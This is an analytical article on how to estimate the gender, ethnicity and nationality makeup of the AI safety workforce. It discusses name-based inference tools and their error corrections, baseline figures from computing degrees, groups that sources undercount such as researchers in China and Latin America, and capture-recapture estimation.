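The estimate is too low even though every label is correct, because people with Chinese and Korean names are 30% of the authors but under 5% of those labelled. If women had been 30 of the 300 authors with Chinese and Korean names and 170 of the 700 others, the estimate would have been too high, at 23.6%. Someone compiling the data can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low without knowing the share of women in each group.

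The classified authors may also be unrepresentative of their group. For example, a researcher from Shanghai who publishes as Grace stays in the data, while a colleague who uses her Chinese name drops out. If people with English first names are more likely to have studied or settled abroad, the remaining 30 authors would be a poor guide to the other 270.

AI safety probably has many authors with Chinese or Korean names. Institutions in China account for at least 12% of the articles in ETO's broad count, and researchers with these names also work in the United States and Britain.

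### Correcting the share of women

If a tool's error rates are known, an analyst can correct for wrong labels. Let p be the true share of women among the people the tool classifies. **Sensitivity** is the proportion of women it labels as women, and **specificity** is the proportion of men it labels as men. Then:

observed share of women = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts correctly labeled women, and the second counts men whom the tool has mistaken for women. Take a true share of 20%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

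0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22

The observed share is 22%, although the tool is wrong twice as often for women as for men. There are four times as many men, so even a low error rate among them produces many false women. To recover the true share, the analyst solves for p:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

p = (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17/0.85 = 0.20

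The next table applies the first formula to the benchmark error rates, ignoring unclassified names. The rates for social scientists in general are estimates based on the overall error rate and the ratio between women and men.

| People tested and tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share if 20% are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authors, Gender API, 2018 | 91.1% | 97.0% | 20.6% |
| Scientific authors, genderize.io, 2018 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 23.6% |
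| Marathon runners, Gender API | 87.9% | 95.3% | 21.3% |
| Marathon runners, NamSor | 94.9% | 95.5% | 22.6% |
| Social scientists, genderize.io | 93% | 98% | 20.2% |
| Chinese social scientists, genderize.io | 57% | 87% | 21.8% |

In the last row, the observed share is close to the truth because large errors in both directions happen to cancel at a true share of 20%. Nearly half of the people labeled as women would be men. At a true share of 10%, the tool's estimate would be about 17%, and at 30% it would be about 26%. A compiler tracking women's share among Chinese researchers would therefore see a rise of 20 points as a rise of about 9.

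The correction depends heavily on specificity. With an observed share of 22% and a sensitivity of 90%, raising specificity from 95% to 98% would give a corrected share of 22.7%, and lowering it to 92% would give 17.1%. Changing sensitivity by five points in either direction moves the result by only about one point.

Error rates also differ between groups of names, so an analyst should correct each group separately and then combine the results, weighting each group by its real size. A single correction based on European authors would be wrong for a field with many Chinese authors. The formula does not cover people the tool left unclassified.

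*Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* excluded ambiguous names, then slightly adjusted the cutoffs for assigning gender to balance the probability of error for men and women. This reduces bias only if the tool's probabilities are accurate for the people under study.

### Ethnicity and the US census

Methods for inferring ethnicity usually rely on surnames. For each common surname, the US census gives the proportion of people in each racial category, and tools use these proportions as probabilities for anyone with that name. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski et al., 2022) used these figures, along with first names from mortgage applications, to study American authors in Web of Science. It adjusted the first-name data to match the census because mortgage applicants are not typical of the population.

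They found that a cutoff distorts the results, because some groups have more distinctive names than others. If 55% of people with a surname are White and 40% are Black, a tool that picks the most likely category labels all of them White. A 90% cutoff excludes all of them but keeps people with a surname that is almost exclusively Vietnamese. Black and White Americans share many surnames as a result of slavery, and White Americans are more numerous, so the errors mostly misclassify Black authors as White. According to Pipal and colleagues, the study found an undercount of Black people of about 19% and an overcount of White people of 16%.

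Surnames predict race more accurately when combined with a person's address. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the surname with the racial composition of the neighborhood. Pipal and colleagues tested a tool of this type on North Carolina voters, who report their own race when they register. Using surnames alone, it correctly labeled 17% of Black voters and labeled 82% of them White. When neighborhoods were added, it correctly labeled 63% of Black voters. Papers and staff pages don't give home addresses, so a study of AI safety researchers would be limited to the surname-only version or to tools that use the full name.

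Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group, instead of giving each person a single label, can improve estimates of a group's share. The sample was designed so that a quarter of the voters were Black. Labels based on surnames alone put the share at 5.5%, whereas probabilities from pyethnicity, a tool that reads full names, came within 0.3 percentage points of the true share. But weights did worse than labels at measuring differences between groups. They understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 58% to 81%, compared with 36% to 65% for labels. An analyst comparing the seniority of Black and White safety researchers would face the same difficulty.

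Language models add the problem of refusals. Claude Haiku labeled only half of the voters and got 89% of those right, and its labels implied a Black share of 9.7%. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half that pyethnicity was most confident about, it got 94% right. Haiku also answered "unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so a correction that uses one set of error rates for each race would not remove the bias.

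The census categories fit an international field badly. "Asian" covers an engineer born in California, a student from Seoul and a professor in Delhi, and "African American" is not a meaningful category for a researcher who lives in Nairobi. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, 5.9% of respondents wrote their own description instead of choosing an American category. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer science faculty, used five tools for inferring race and had to match their categories to its own by hand.

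Ethnicity tools fail for different groups than gender tools do. The best one that Lockhart and colleagues tested misclassified fewer than 10% of Chinese and Korean authors, whose gender is hard to infer from their names, but more than half of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors. For AI safety, such a tool might give a reasonable estimate of the share of authors with East Asian names, but its count of Black researchers would be close to worthless without a check against self-reports. Neither figure would show nationality or country of birth.

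### Ethical objections and the case for group estimates

Gender tools can label people only as men or women, so they could not have correctly classified any of the 139 nonbinary respondents in Lockhart and colleagues' study. Genderize.io was wrong about 57% of the study's transgender respondents, mostly because many of them were nonbinary. In the 2024 EA Survey, 4% of those who gave their gender were nonbinary. If AI safety has a similar share, a name-based study of 1,000 researchers would misclassify or drop about 40 nonbinary people.

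The people in the data have not agreed to be labeled, and some choose a neutral name or publish under initials to avoid it. Lockhart and colleagues cite research in which people considered misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person. Racial labels have a worse history than gender labels, since colonial and eugenic administrations used them to control people.

Wrong or missing labels can also have practical consequences. Some papers now include a statement of the estimated gender balance of the work they cite. Wang and colleagues compared 216 such papers with 432 similar ones. In the papers with statements, the share of cited authors with recognizably female names was seven percentage points higher, and the share whose names didn't indicate gender was almost nine points lower. The comparison doesn't prove that the statements caused the difference, but an experiment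 is consistent with that explanation. Participants who learned what share of their chosen scholars were women were much more likely to add a Western woman next, but hardly more likely to add an Asian woman. A funder that used names to monitor gender balance in AI safety programs would likewise give them little credit for recruiting women with Chinese names.

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody can reasonably estimate the size of the errors in a new setting, and that results without self-reported data for comparison "should not be taken seriously". Santamaría and Mihaljević, whose benchmark helped people choose a tool, also became more critical. In 2019, they and two colleagues concluded that studies of publications can be gender-inclusive only if they don't use names or photographs as proxies for gender.

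Defenders of inferring gender and ethnicity from names argue that some disparities would stay invisible without estimates. Nobody can survey every author of the past 50 years, and in their benchmark Santamaría and Mihaljević considered automated inference unavoidable for historical studies on that scale. Researchers can estimate that women wrote 20% of a field's papers without publishing a label for any particular author. Lockhart and colleagues accept such group estimates if researchers check the errors on the population they are studying. They also accept names as a measure of how others perceive someone, for example in a study of whether editors discriminate against authors with East Asian names. In other cases, they say, it may be right not to use the tools.

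The case for inferring gender and ethnicity from names is weaker for AI safety than for science as a whole, because the field is small enough to ask people directly. An organization with 20 employees can ask them their gender instead of guessing it from its staff page, and a published estimate for so few people would come close to labeling individuals. The case is stronger for thousands of conference authors, many of whom are outside the AI safety community.

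### Applying the tools to AI safety

No published study appears to have used name-based tools on people who write AI safety papers or work at safety organizations. MATS and AE Studio both used self-reported gender. *Voices of Her* (2023) is one of the closest cases, and tries to identify the women among about 78,000 researchers across AI. Estimates for machine learning conferences also use name-based tools.

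Such a study would be fairly easy. Roytburg and Miller have already identified 13,426 authors who wrote at least partly on safety. Someone could run their first names through two or three tools, report the results separately for East Asian and other names, and state how many people each tool left out.

Measuring the errors is harder. If 20% of classified authors are women and an analyst obtained the self-reported gender of 200 drawn at random, the sample would include about 40 women and 160 men. At a specificity of 95%, chance alone would make the specificity estimate uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, which could move a corrected share of 20% women to roughly 17% or 23%. That would still distinguish AE Studio's 10% from the roughly 30% among recent MATS applicants, at least for authors whose names the tools can classify.

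The analyst could also email all 13,426 authors. At Lockhart and colleagues' 14% response rate, about 1,900 would answer, far more than in any survey of alignment researchers so far. Names could help to detect whether women and men replied at different rates. If the tools classified 24% of respondents as women but only 18% of nonrespondents, women had probably replied at a higher rate, and the analyst could adjust the survey result without publishing a label for anyone.

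## Baseline figures for computer science and machine learning

Even with a perfect survey of AI safety authors, whether the share of women is low depends on the **baseline**, the composition of the larger group with which someone compares the field. Suppose 28% of the applicants to an AI safety program are women, which is close to what MATS has reported. That is far below women's share of all US degrees, which is nearly 60% according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics. But it is slightly above their share of new computer science doctorates, which is about 24%.

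The choice of baseline also matters for location. If half of a sample of AI safety researchers worked in the United States, that would be about twelve times the US share of the world's population, but perhaps not far above the US share of AI researchers.

### What a comparison group has to match

Comparing AI safety with all graduates shows whether women are underrepresented for any reason, including what they chose to study at 18. The comparison with computer science PhDs is narrower and shows whether AI safety attracts a smaller share of women than the discipline that supplies many of its researchers. A field can match the share of women among computer science PhDs and still fall below their share among all graduates, because many women leave computer science, or never enter it, before they could apply.

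For the second kind of comparison, the baseline should match the field in subject, career stage, country and year. If the people in question come from several backgrounds, no single group will match, but an analyst can combine groups:

B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

Here w is the proportion of the field with a given background, b is the share of women among everyone with that background, and B is the expected share of women in the field if it drew men and women at equal rates from each background.

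### Degrees in computing

The standard source for North America is the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the 55th in an annual series. The association invited 226 departments, colleges and schools, and staff at 141 of them (62%) sent in figures. All but eight were in the United States. Because the survey goes to departments instead of students, its gender figures come from university records, which usually contain what students entered on a form, and are not inferred from names.

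Departments don't always answer the survey, and the association warns that larger and more research-intensive ones may report more consistently. It therefore calculates most trends only from departments that reported every year. The survey also covers only institutions that grant PhDs, so its bachelor's figures leave out small teaching colleges and some large online universities.

The first four rows of the table come from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* and the last from its companion section, *Bachelor's Programs*. The percentages for women exclude people whose gender the department did not know. The first row comes from an unlabeled table that appears to count applications. The first two rows include computer engineering and information programs.

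| Group | Number | Women | Foreign or nonresident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to doctoral programs, 2025 | 47,267 | 23.8% | 77% |
| Offers of doctoral places, 2025 | 5,955 | 26.4% | 71% |
| New computer science doctoral students, 2025 | 2,803 | 24.0% | 64% |
| Computer science doctorates, 2024–25 | 1,909 | 23.6% | 50% |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees, 2024–25 | 41,858 | 25.1% | 14% |

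Women's share barely changes from one stage to the next. Their share of doctoral graduates has also stayed flat since 2020, although departments that reported every year awarded 51% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020.

The gender of 152 doctoral graduates is missing, so the true share of women is between 22% and 30%. Missing answers affect the residency figure more. The association reports that 50.4% of graduates are nonresidents (962 of 1,909), but that total includes 410 graduates whose residency status it doesn't know. Among the rest, 64% are nonresidents. Anyone comparing the foreign share of a fellowship with that of PhD graduates could justifiably use either figure.

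The Taulbee Survey gives ethnicity only for US residents. Of those who earned computer science doctorates, 57.9% were White, 30.9% Asian, 4.8% Hispanic (26 people) and 2.6% Black (14 people). These percentages are a poor comparison for the EA Survey, in which 75% of respondents were White, because the EA Survey includes people in every country and the Taulbee figures omit the ethnicity of at least half the graduates.

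The share of women also varies by ethnicity. Women earned 30% of the computer science bachelor's degrees awarded to Asian residents and 31% of those awarded to Black residents, but only 19% of those awarded to White residents. If a program recruited only American graduates, three quarters of them White and one quarter Asian, and appealed equally to men and women, we would expect about 22% of its recruits to be women (0.75 × 19% + 0.25 × 30%). The difference is smaller among doctoral graduates, where women make up 25% of White residents and 28% of Asian residents.

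Stanford HAI uses a federal database that covers US colleges and universities of all kinds. Few universities classify any degree as artificial intelligence, so Stanford HAI groups majors that a White House report identified as relevant. The "AI software" group includes computational and applied mathematics as well as computer programming.

| US degrees, 2023–24 | Women, AI software | Women, AI hardware | Nonresidents, AI software |
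|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 27% | 21% | 11% |
| Master's | 36% | 27% | 67% |
| PhD | 31% | 24% | 55% |

Women are 31% of PhD graduates in this table but 23.6% in the Taulbee figures, which cover the same degree level one year later. Part of the gap may come from departments that did not answer the Taulbee Survey, but differences in which majors are counted probably matter more. In the Taulbee data, women earned 45.5% of doctorates in information, a field that borders on library science, and 21.6% of those in computer engineering. Women's share of engineering degrees also depends on which majors are counted. Women earned 26.6% of US engineering degrees in 2024, according to Women in Academia Report's *Women Earned One Quarter of All Engineering Degrees Awarded in 2024* (2026), but 20.4% when manufacturing and construction degrees are included.

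### AI authors and professional profiles

For people already working in AI, Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors outside China from their papers, data repositories and models. In 2025 the dataset had 220,520 people in the United States, of whom 27.7% were women. Women made up 27.4% in the United Kingdom, 29.6% in Canada, 21.8% in Germany and 17.5% in Japan. The average across the 21 countries, weighted by number of people, was 26.5%. In almost every country, the ratio of men to women has stayed flat since 2010.

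Zeki probably inferred gender from names or similar clues. If its method made errors at the same rates as NamSor did with marathon runners, the true American share would be about 25.6%.

The dataset also probably misses many Japanese researchers, since it contains 6,280 people in Japan and 6,610 in Singapore, although Japan has about 20 times the population. Gaps like this affect any baseline for location. The United States has 42% of the people in the 21 countries, but if China had as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, the American share would fall to 30%. A sample of AI safety researchers with half its members in the United States would be well above that share. It would be even further above the 21% of safety articles that ETO credits to American institutions, though ETO's figure counts papers and is affected by missing affiliations.

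LinkedIn profiles give different results again. WomenTech Network, which compiles statistics on women in technology, lists three figures that originate with LinkedIn:

- Women were 34.3% of AI professionals in the United States in 2025.
- They were 30.5% of AI professionals worldwide in 2024.
- They were 26% of the people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% of those hired into other jobs.

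The two American figures are for the same year but differ by eight percentage points. One covers everyone in the profession and the other only new hires, so women's share of the profession may be about to fall. "AI professional" could also be a broader category than "AI role", if it includes people in marketing who list AI skills on their profiles. The hiring figure is the better match for engineers whom AI companies have recently recruited to their safety teams. All three figures probably also rest on inferred gender.

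Machine learning conferences are a closer match for safety researchers who publish. A conference can ask for gender at registration, which produces self-reported data on attendees but not on authors. These groups differ because recruiters attend without writing papers and many authors don't attend. The conference section of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* is about the Women in Machine Learning workshop at NeurIPS. Since the workshop is aimed at women, its participants cannot serve as a baseline for women's share of NeurIPS.

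In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about advanced AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees were 87 men, 8 women and 2 people of another gender. Their median age was about 30, estimated from when they finished their first degree, and 38 of them were PhD students.

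Women were therefore 8% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. If a quarter of the people who submit papers were women, a sample would rarely include so few by chance. But the interviewees also had to agree to talk, and women may have been less likely to agree.

Hardly any of Gates's interviewees worked on long-term AI safety, yet their gender balance was almost the same as that of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. By this comparison, alignment research seems to have about the same proportion of women as ordinary machine learning, but that proportion is less than half the one among PhD graduates. The PhD figure deserves more weight because it comes from university records and covers 1,757 people of known gender.

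### From first degree to country of work

Talent trackers combine the country where researchers work now with the country of their first degree, which roughly indicates where they grew up. Gates's data make a small tracker possible.

| Country | Interviewees with a first degree from there | Interviewees working there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 57 |
| China | 11 | 4 |
| India | 11 | 0 or 1 |
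| Canada | 6 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 |

Among the interviewees, 28% earned their first degree in the United States and 59% worked there. If 59% of AI safety researchers also worked in the United States, someone who compared that figure with the baseline for first degrees would wrongly conclude that the field was unusually American.

The Taulbee Survey follows people only from doctorate to first job. Departments knew the location of 1,472 people with new US computing doctorates. Of these, 92.9% had taken a job in the United States, 1.6% in China and 0.3% in India. Since at least half of the computer science doctorates went to nonresidents, most of these foreign graduates must have stayed. However, departments had lost track of another 621 people, so the share of all graduates who stayed could be from 65% to 95%. It is probably below 92.9%, because departments are more likely to lose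 touch with graduates who have moved abroad.

Zeki's data cover moves between countries at any point in a career. The 12-month rolling average of the net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, the annual gain dropped from about 3,900 people to about 300. Even 3,900 is under 2% of the people already there, so the change has had little effect so far on where AI researchers work. It matters more for a baseline of newcomers, because a training program whose latest cohort had fewer foreign fellows in the United States might only be following the wider trend.

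Stanford HAI's chart shows that India had a net outflow of AI talent of 16.9 in 2025, the largest of the 21 countries, although its losses had shrunk greatly. The index's policy chapter describes India as turning from a net exporter of AI talent into a net absorber, but the direction of its flow is less clear than that description suggests.

### Setting 28% against the baselines

The table compares the invented applicant pool, in which 28% are women, with each group.

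| Comparison group | Women | Difference from 28% | How gender was recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's graduates, US and Canada, 2024–25 | 25.1% | 3 points above | University records |
| Applications to computing doctoral programs, US and Canada, 2025 | 23.8% | 4 points above | University records |
| Computer science PhD graduates, US and Canada, 2024–25 | 23.6% | 4 points above | University records |
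| AI software PhD graduates, US, 2023–24 | 31% | 3 points below | University records |
| Researchers with conference submissions, Gates's interviews, 2022 | 8% | 20 points above | Interview project's data |
| AI authors and inventors, US, 2025 | 27.7% | About equal | Probably inferred |
| New hires in AI roles, US, 2025 | 26% | 2 points above | Probably inferred |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, US, 2025 | 34.3% | 6 points below | Probably inferred |

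Bachelor's graduates are too junior to compare with many applicants to a program like MATS, where well over half of the ninth cohort's applicants had a master's degree or doctorate. They are also mostly US residents, while AI safety programs recruit internationally. PhD graduates are a better match for an international pool, but they have completed a doctorate, which many applicants have not started. Authors and industry staff include people with decades of experience.

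Applicants to doctoral programs are the closest match in both career stage and country. Most have a first or second degree, want to learn research and are applying to North American institutions from abroad. Among bachelor's graduates, PhD graduates, conference authors and industry staff, PhD graduates would be the best available baseline for a research program in the United States. The share of women in the applicant pool is about four percentage points above either baseline. Analyzing a program in London would require British figures, which the Taulbee Survey does not have.

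The four-point difference is small, and both figures are uncertain. Doctoral applicants often apply to several departments, so the baseline counts applications instead of people, and it would be skewed if men and women sent different numbers of applications. The difference would disappear if 38% of the program's applicants had left the gender question blank, as in MATS's tenth cohort, and only 17% of those who left it blank were women.

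The formula for mixed backgrounds gives a less favorable result. Weighting the shares of women in AI software degrees by the degrees held in MATS's ninth cohort gives an expected share of about 31%, so 28% is slightly below the baseline. This is mostly because the share among master's graduates is high, at 36%. Many people probably take those degrees to get a programming job rather than to do research, so doctoral applicants remain the better comparison. But together the two results support only the conclusion that a pool with 28% women is roughly as male as computing in general.

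The 10% figure for AE Studio's alignment sample is lower than every figure in the table except the one from Gates's interviews. Even the top of its confidence interval, 17%, is well below the share among PhD graduates. The sample looks atypical against any of the larger baselines, though the survey's recruitment through LessWrong could explain the gap.

### Baselines for policy and governance staff

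Few people who write about AI regulation professionally needed a computer science degree for the job. Many studied law, economics, political science or international relations, which have a different gender balance from computer science. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports that men are still the majority of graduates in computer science and engineering, while the social sciences have moved toward balance.

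In 2018–19, women earned 58.3% of all US master's degrees and 78.7% of those in public administration, according to Women in Academia Report's *Master's Degrees Awarded in Many Disciplines Are Heavily Segregated by Gender*. The second figure is probably too high a baseline for AI policy, since most public administration graduates go into other kinds of government and public service work. Neither figure is a suitable baseline for officials at the European AI Office, because both cover only US degrees. It would be more exact to compare lawyers with recent law graduates and economists with recent economics graduates, in the country where they trained.

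If one of an organization's ten engineers and seven of its ten policy analysts are women, women make up 40% of its staff, far above the baseline for computer science. But they are only 10% of the engineers, compared with 70% of the analysts. The shortage of women in technical work would be visible only if the two groups were compared with baselines separately.

The same applies to the whole field. McAleese's headcount has 604 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. With 23.6% as the expected share of women in the technical part and 58.3% in the rest, the combined baseline is:

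0.55 × 23.6% + 0.45 × 58.3% = 39%

The figure for all master's degrees is only a stand-in for policy, advocacy and operations staff. If the right figure for those staff were 50%, the combined baseline would be about 35%. Depending on which figure is used, a workforce with 28% women would be 7 to 11 points below its baseline, while an applicant pool for a technical program with the same share would be about four points above its own baseline.

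## People whom the sources miss

Leaving people out makes a headcount too low, but it changes a percentage only if those people differ from the ones counted. The likely error therefore depends on which group is missing.

### Company and government staff

McAleese's 105 FTEs and Olson's 373 people are both estimates of full-time safety staff at large AI companies. Neither includes engineers who spend one day a week on safety. A thousand such engineers would add 1,000 people to the field, but only 200 FTEs. Counts based on papers miss people who don't publish. The sources therefore probably undercount both the field as a whole and the people in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are based. The effect on the share of women is unknown, because the companies don't appear to publish the gender balance of their safety teams.

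McAleese guessed that the British, European and American government bodies had a total of 135 full-time-equivalent staff. These staff may be reluctant to answer a survey about AI risk, even an anonymous one. Many government jobs are open mainly to citizens, so a survey that misses these people probably overstates the share of foreigners in the field.

A compiler who lists staff for the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the government institutes, could count people twice rather than miss them. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association, launched in February 2025, as a network of existing institutions. It represents China abroad and advises the government, but does not appear to be set up to test AI models itself. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*,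 its people already work at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions.

### Academics and independent researchers

Academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety may be the largest missing group. About five in six safety papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2026 had no detected link to a safety organization or funder. Surveys and staff lists therefore probably undercount professors and doctoral students.

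Compilers often start from earlier lists, so an omission can persist for years. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, extended a collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and some individual authors, chosen from references in previous work. The list includes Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A university group that earlier authors overlooked would have had little chance of being included.

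Sources may undercount or overcount independent researchers. These researchers aren't listed on an employer's staff page, so headcounts such as McAleese's 2025 table tend to miss them. But many of them publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a survey advertised there probably overrepresents them.

### Researchers in China

The evidence on China varies widely depending on the counting method. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. By mid-2026 the database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Nathan Labenz,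 the podcast's host, estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

| Source | What it measures | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2025 | Technical FTEs at listed organizations | Under 2% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Articles on AI safety, broadly defined | 12% |
| Concordia's database and Labenz's estimate, mid-2026 | Papers from China and English-speaking countries | About 15% to 50% |

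The last row uses 300 for "a few hundred" and excludes the rest of the world. Labenz's figure is a guess, and he may not have used Concordia's rules for what counts as a safety paper. Even so, the lowest estimate based on papers is several times the one based on staff.

At 55 papers a month, Chinese groups would produce 660 a year. If each paper had five authors and each author worked on two papers, about 1,650 people would be involved, although most would probably not work on safety full time. McAleese's table lists one Chinese group with 10 FTEs.

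The gap is partly real, because China has few full-time safety jobs. ChinaTalk reports that graduates who worry about AI have only a handful of positions open to them outside an underfunded PhD track. China's largest safety institutions are government bodies or have government backing, and safety is one of their many tasks. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to an exception. It has a dedicated safety program and accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database, but it also develops its own language models, so a list of organizations devoted mainly to AI safety would leave it out.

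Searching papers for their funders also works badly for finding Chinese researchers. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. A Chinese safety researcher is therefore unlikely to thank an American foundation in a paper, which is one of the signs the AI Safety Research Tracker looks for.

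Company teams in China are also growing. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Other Chinese companies sell safety services, so a compiler who searches for nonprofits won't find them.

Language adds to the undercount, though probably by less than it seems. ETO found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole, but it considered only articles with English titles or abstracts. The same limit applies to work in any other language. But researchers who publish in both Chinese and English still appear in the data, so the share of people missed is smaller than the share of papers missed.

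### Low- and middle-income countries

About 145 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, or about 7%, lived in low- and middle-income countries. Roughly half of them lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. That leaves about 70 people for more than 100 other countries, too few to describe any one of those countries.

The best regional evidence is for Latin America. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, written by a Brazilian who has worked on digital risks at the Oxford Internet Institute, maps the people and organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The largest community is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members. It runs courses, weekly workshops and a six-month scholarship for new researchers. Two better-known programs, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

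The author found no university lab in the region for technical alignment research. Members of the Buenos Aires group publish mostly through hackathons, workshops and preprints. The AI Safety Research Tracker leaves out work of this kind, and volunteers rarely appear on staff pages.

The size of the undercount depends on whether a source counts people or FTEs. If 200 members each spent two hours a week on safety, they would add up to only 10 FTEs. Leaving them out would hardly change an estimate of the field's total capacity, but it would remove 200 people from a study of nationality or ethnicity.

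Some Latin Americans appear in the sources, but under other countries. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the region's training efforts as mostly sending people to institutions outside the region.

The narrow definition of AI safety excludes other people too. Most discussion of AI in Latin America concerns bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a set of tests in English and Portuguese, and found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on which minority group the request targets. The map's author considers this technical safety work, but a classifier with separate categories for safety and fairness might put it under fairness.

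### Operations staff, leavers and rejected applicants

Studies of researchers leave out the people who run offices, finances, recruitment and events, which probably makes the field look more male than it is. The EA Survey's figures for women are 21% in research careers and 39% in organization-building careers. If those shares applied to 1,000 researchers and 500 operations staff, women would be 27% of the workforce. Headcounts based on team pages miss fewer operations staff.

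A count of current staff misses everyone who has left. Suppose 100 men and 40 women enter the field, and five years later 70 of the men and 20 of the women remain. The share of women has fallen from 29% to 22%. Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute it entirely to recruitment and miss that half of the women left, compared with 30% of the men. Alumni surveys could show this, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer them.

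Rejected applicants appear only in program records. MATS made 126 offers to the 2,203 people who applied for its tenth cohort, so 2,077 did not get one. Some of them found other jobs in AI safety and some applied again. A study of the workforce should exclude the rest, but a study of barriers to entry should include them, along with people who never applied. The ChinaTalk writer met many ambitious people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full time. Application records miss these people if they have no program to apply to.

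### Characteristics that surveys rarely record

None of the main surveys and program records has published figures on class background, disability or caring duties.

Class could matter a great deal in a field where people often begin with short fellowships and temporary grants. Graduates whose parents can pay their rent between grants can take risks that graduates without that support cannot. Attendance at a famous university is a poor indicator of class, because such universities admit both rich and poor students. A survey could instead ask respondents what job the main earner in their household had when they were 14.

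Employers may know who has asked for disability adjustments at work, but people with an invisible condition may never ask. Caring duties are just as hard to see from outside, and records of participants would miss parents who stay away because a program is full-time.

The EA Survey now asks about country of residence and country of origin, but neither determines nationality. Someone who grew up in India and now lives in California could hold an Indian or an American passport. In 2024, 12.4% of respondents in the United States (about 90 people) and 34.1% of those in the United Kingdom (about 95 people) came from another country. Whether they need a visa depends on their nationality, so anyone studying the effect of immigration rules on AI safety would have to ask about it directly.

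### Why organizers don't ask

In a small organization, even totals can identify a person. An employer that reports no disabled employees among 12 staff one year and one among 13 the next has probably revealed that its newest employee is disabled. This may be why MATS hides its smallest gender groups. In 2019, some senior people in effective altruism worried that others could recognize them from their EA Survey answers. The survey team thought the redacted public data were safe, but suggested that anyone worried about being recognized by the team itself skip questions such as their city and employer. Skipping questions protects respondents, but it means that senior people's answers are disproportionately missing.

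Privacy law also discourages some questions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organizations from processing data on ethnicity or health, including disability, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Britain has kept the same rule. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, so consent is a weak basis for a staff survey. This restriction does not cover gender, which may help explain why figures on gender are more common.

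The law does not cover truly anonymous answers, but a form that asks for employer, city, age and ethnicity may identify someone even without a name. An organizer could ask about ethnicity on a separate form with no other questions, though they then couldn't tell whether, say, Black respondents were more junior than White ones.

The EA Survey team acknowledges that its default racial categories come mainly from the United States and may not suit other countries, although respondents can write their own description. Brazil's census, for example, has a category, *parda*, for people of mixed ancestry. Someone who uses it there might choose Hispanic, Black, White or "other" on an American form, or skip the question. Adding up such answers across countries gives a percentage with no clear meaning. Asking people whether they belong to an ethnic minority where they live would give more comparable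 answers, but would not show which groups are missing.

### Estimating the missing people from two lists

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many people are missing from every list. The method, **capture–recapture**, comes from the study of wild animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

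With people, two lists replace the two catches. Let N be the unknown size of the field, n₁ the number of people on one list, n₂ the number on the other and m the number on both. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the share of the second list that is also on the first should be about the same as the first list's share of the whole field:

m/n₂ = n₁/N

so N = n₁ × n₂/m

Suppose 400 AI safety researchers registered for a conference, 300 appear on staff pages and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300/60 = 2,000. The two lists contain 640 different people, so another 1,360 would be on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is about 1,600 to 2,400.

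The estimate also depends on matching names correctly. If the compiler missed 20 of the 60 matches because people spelled their names differently, the overlap would fall to 40 and the estimate would rise to 3,000.

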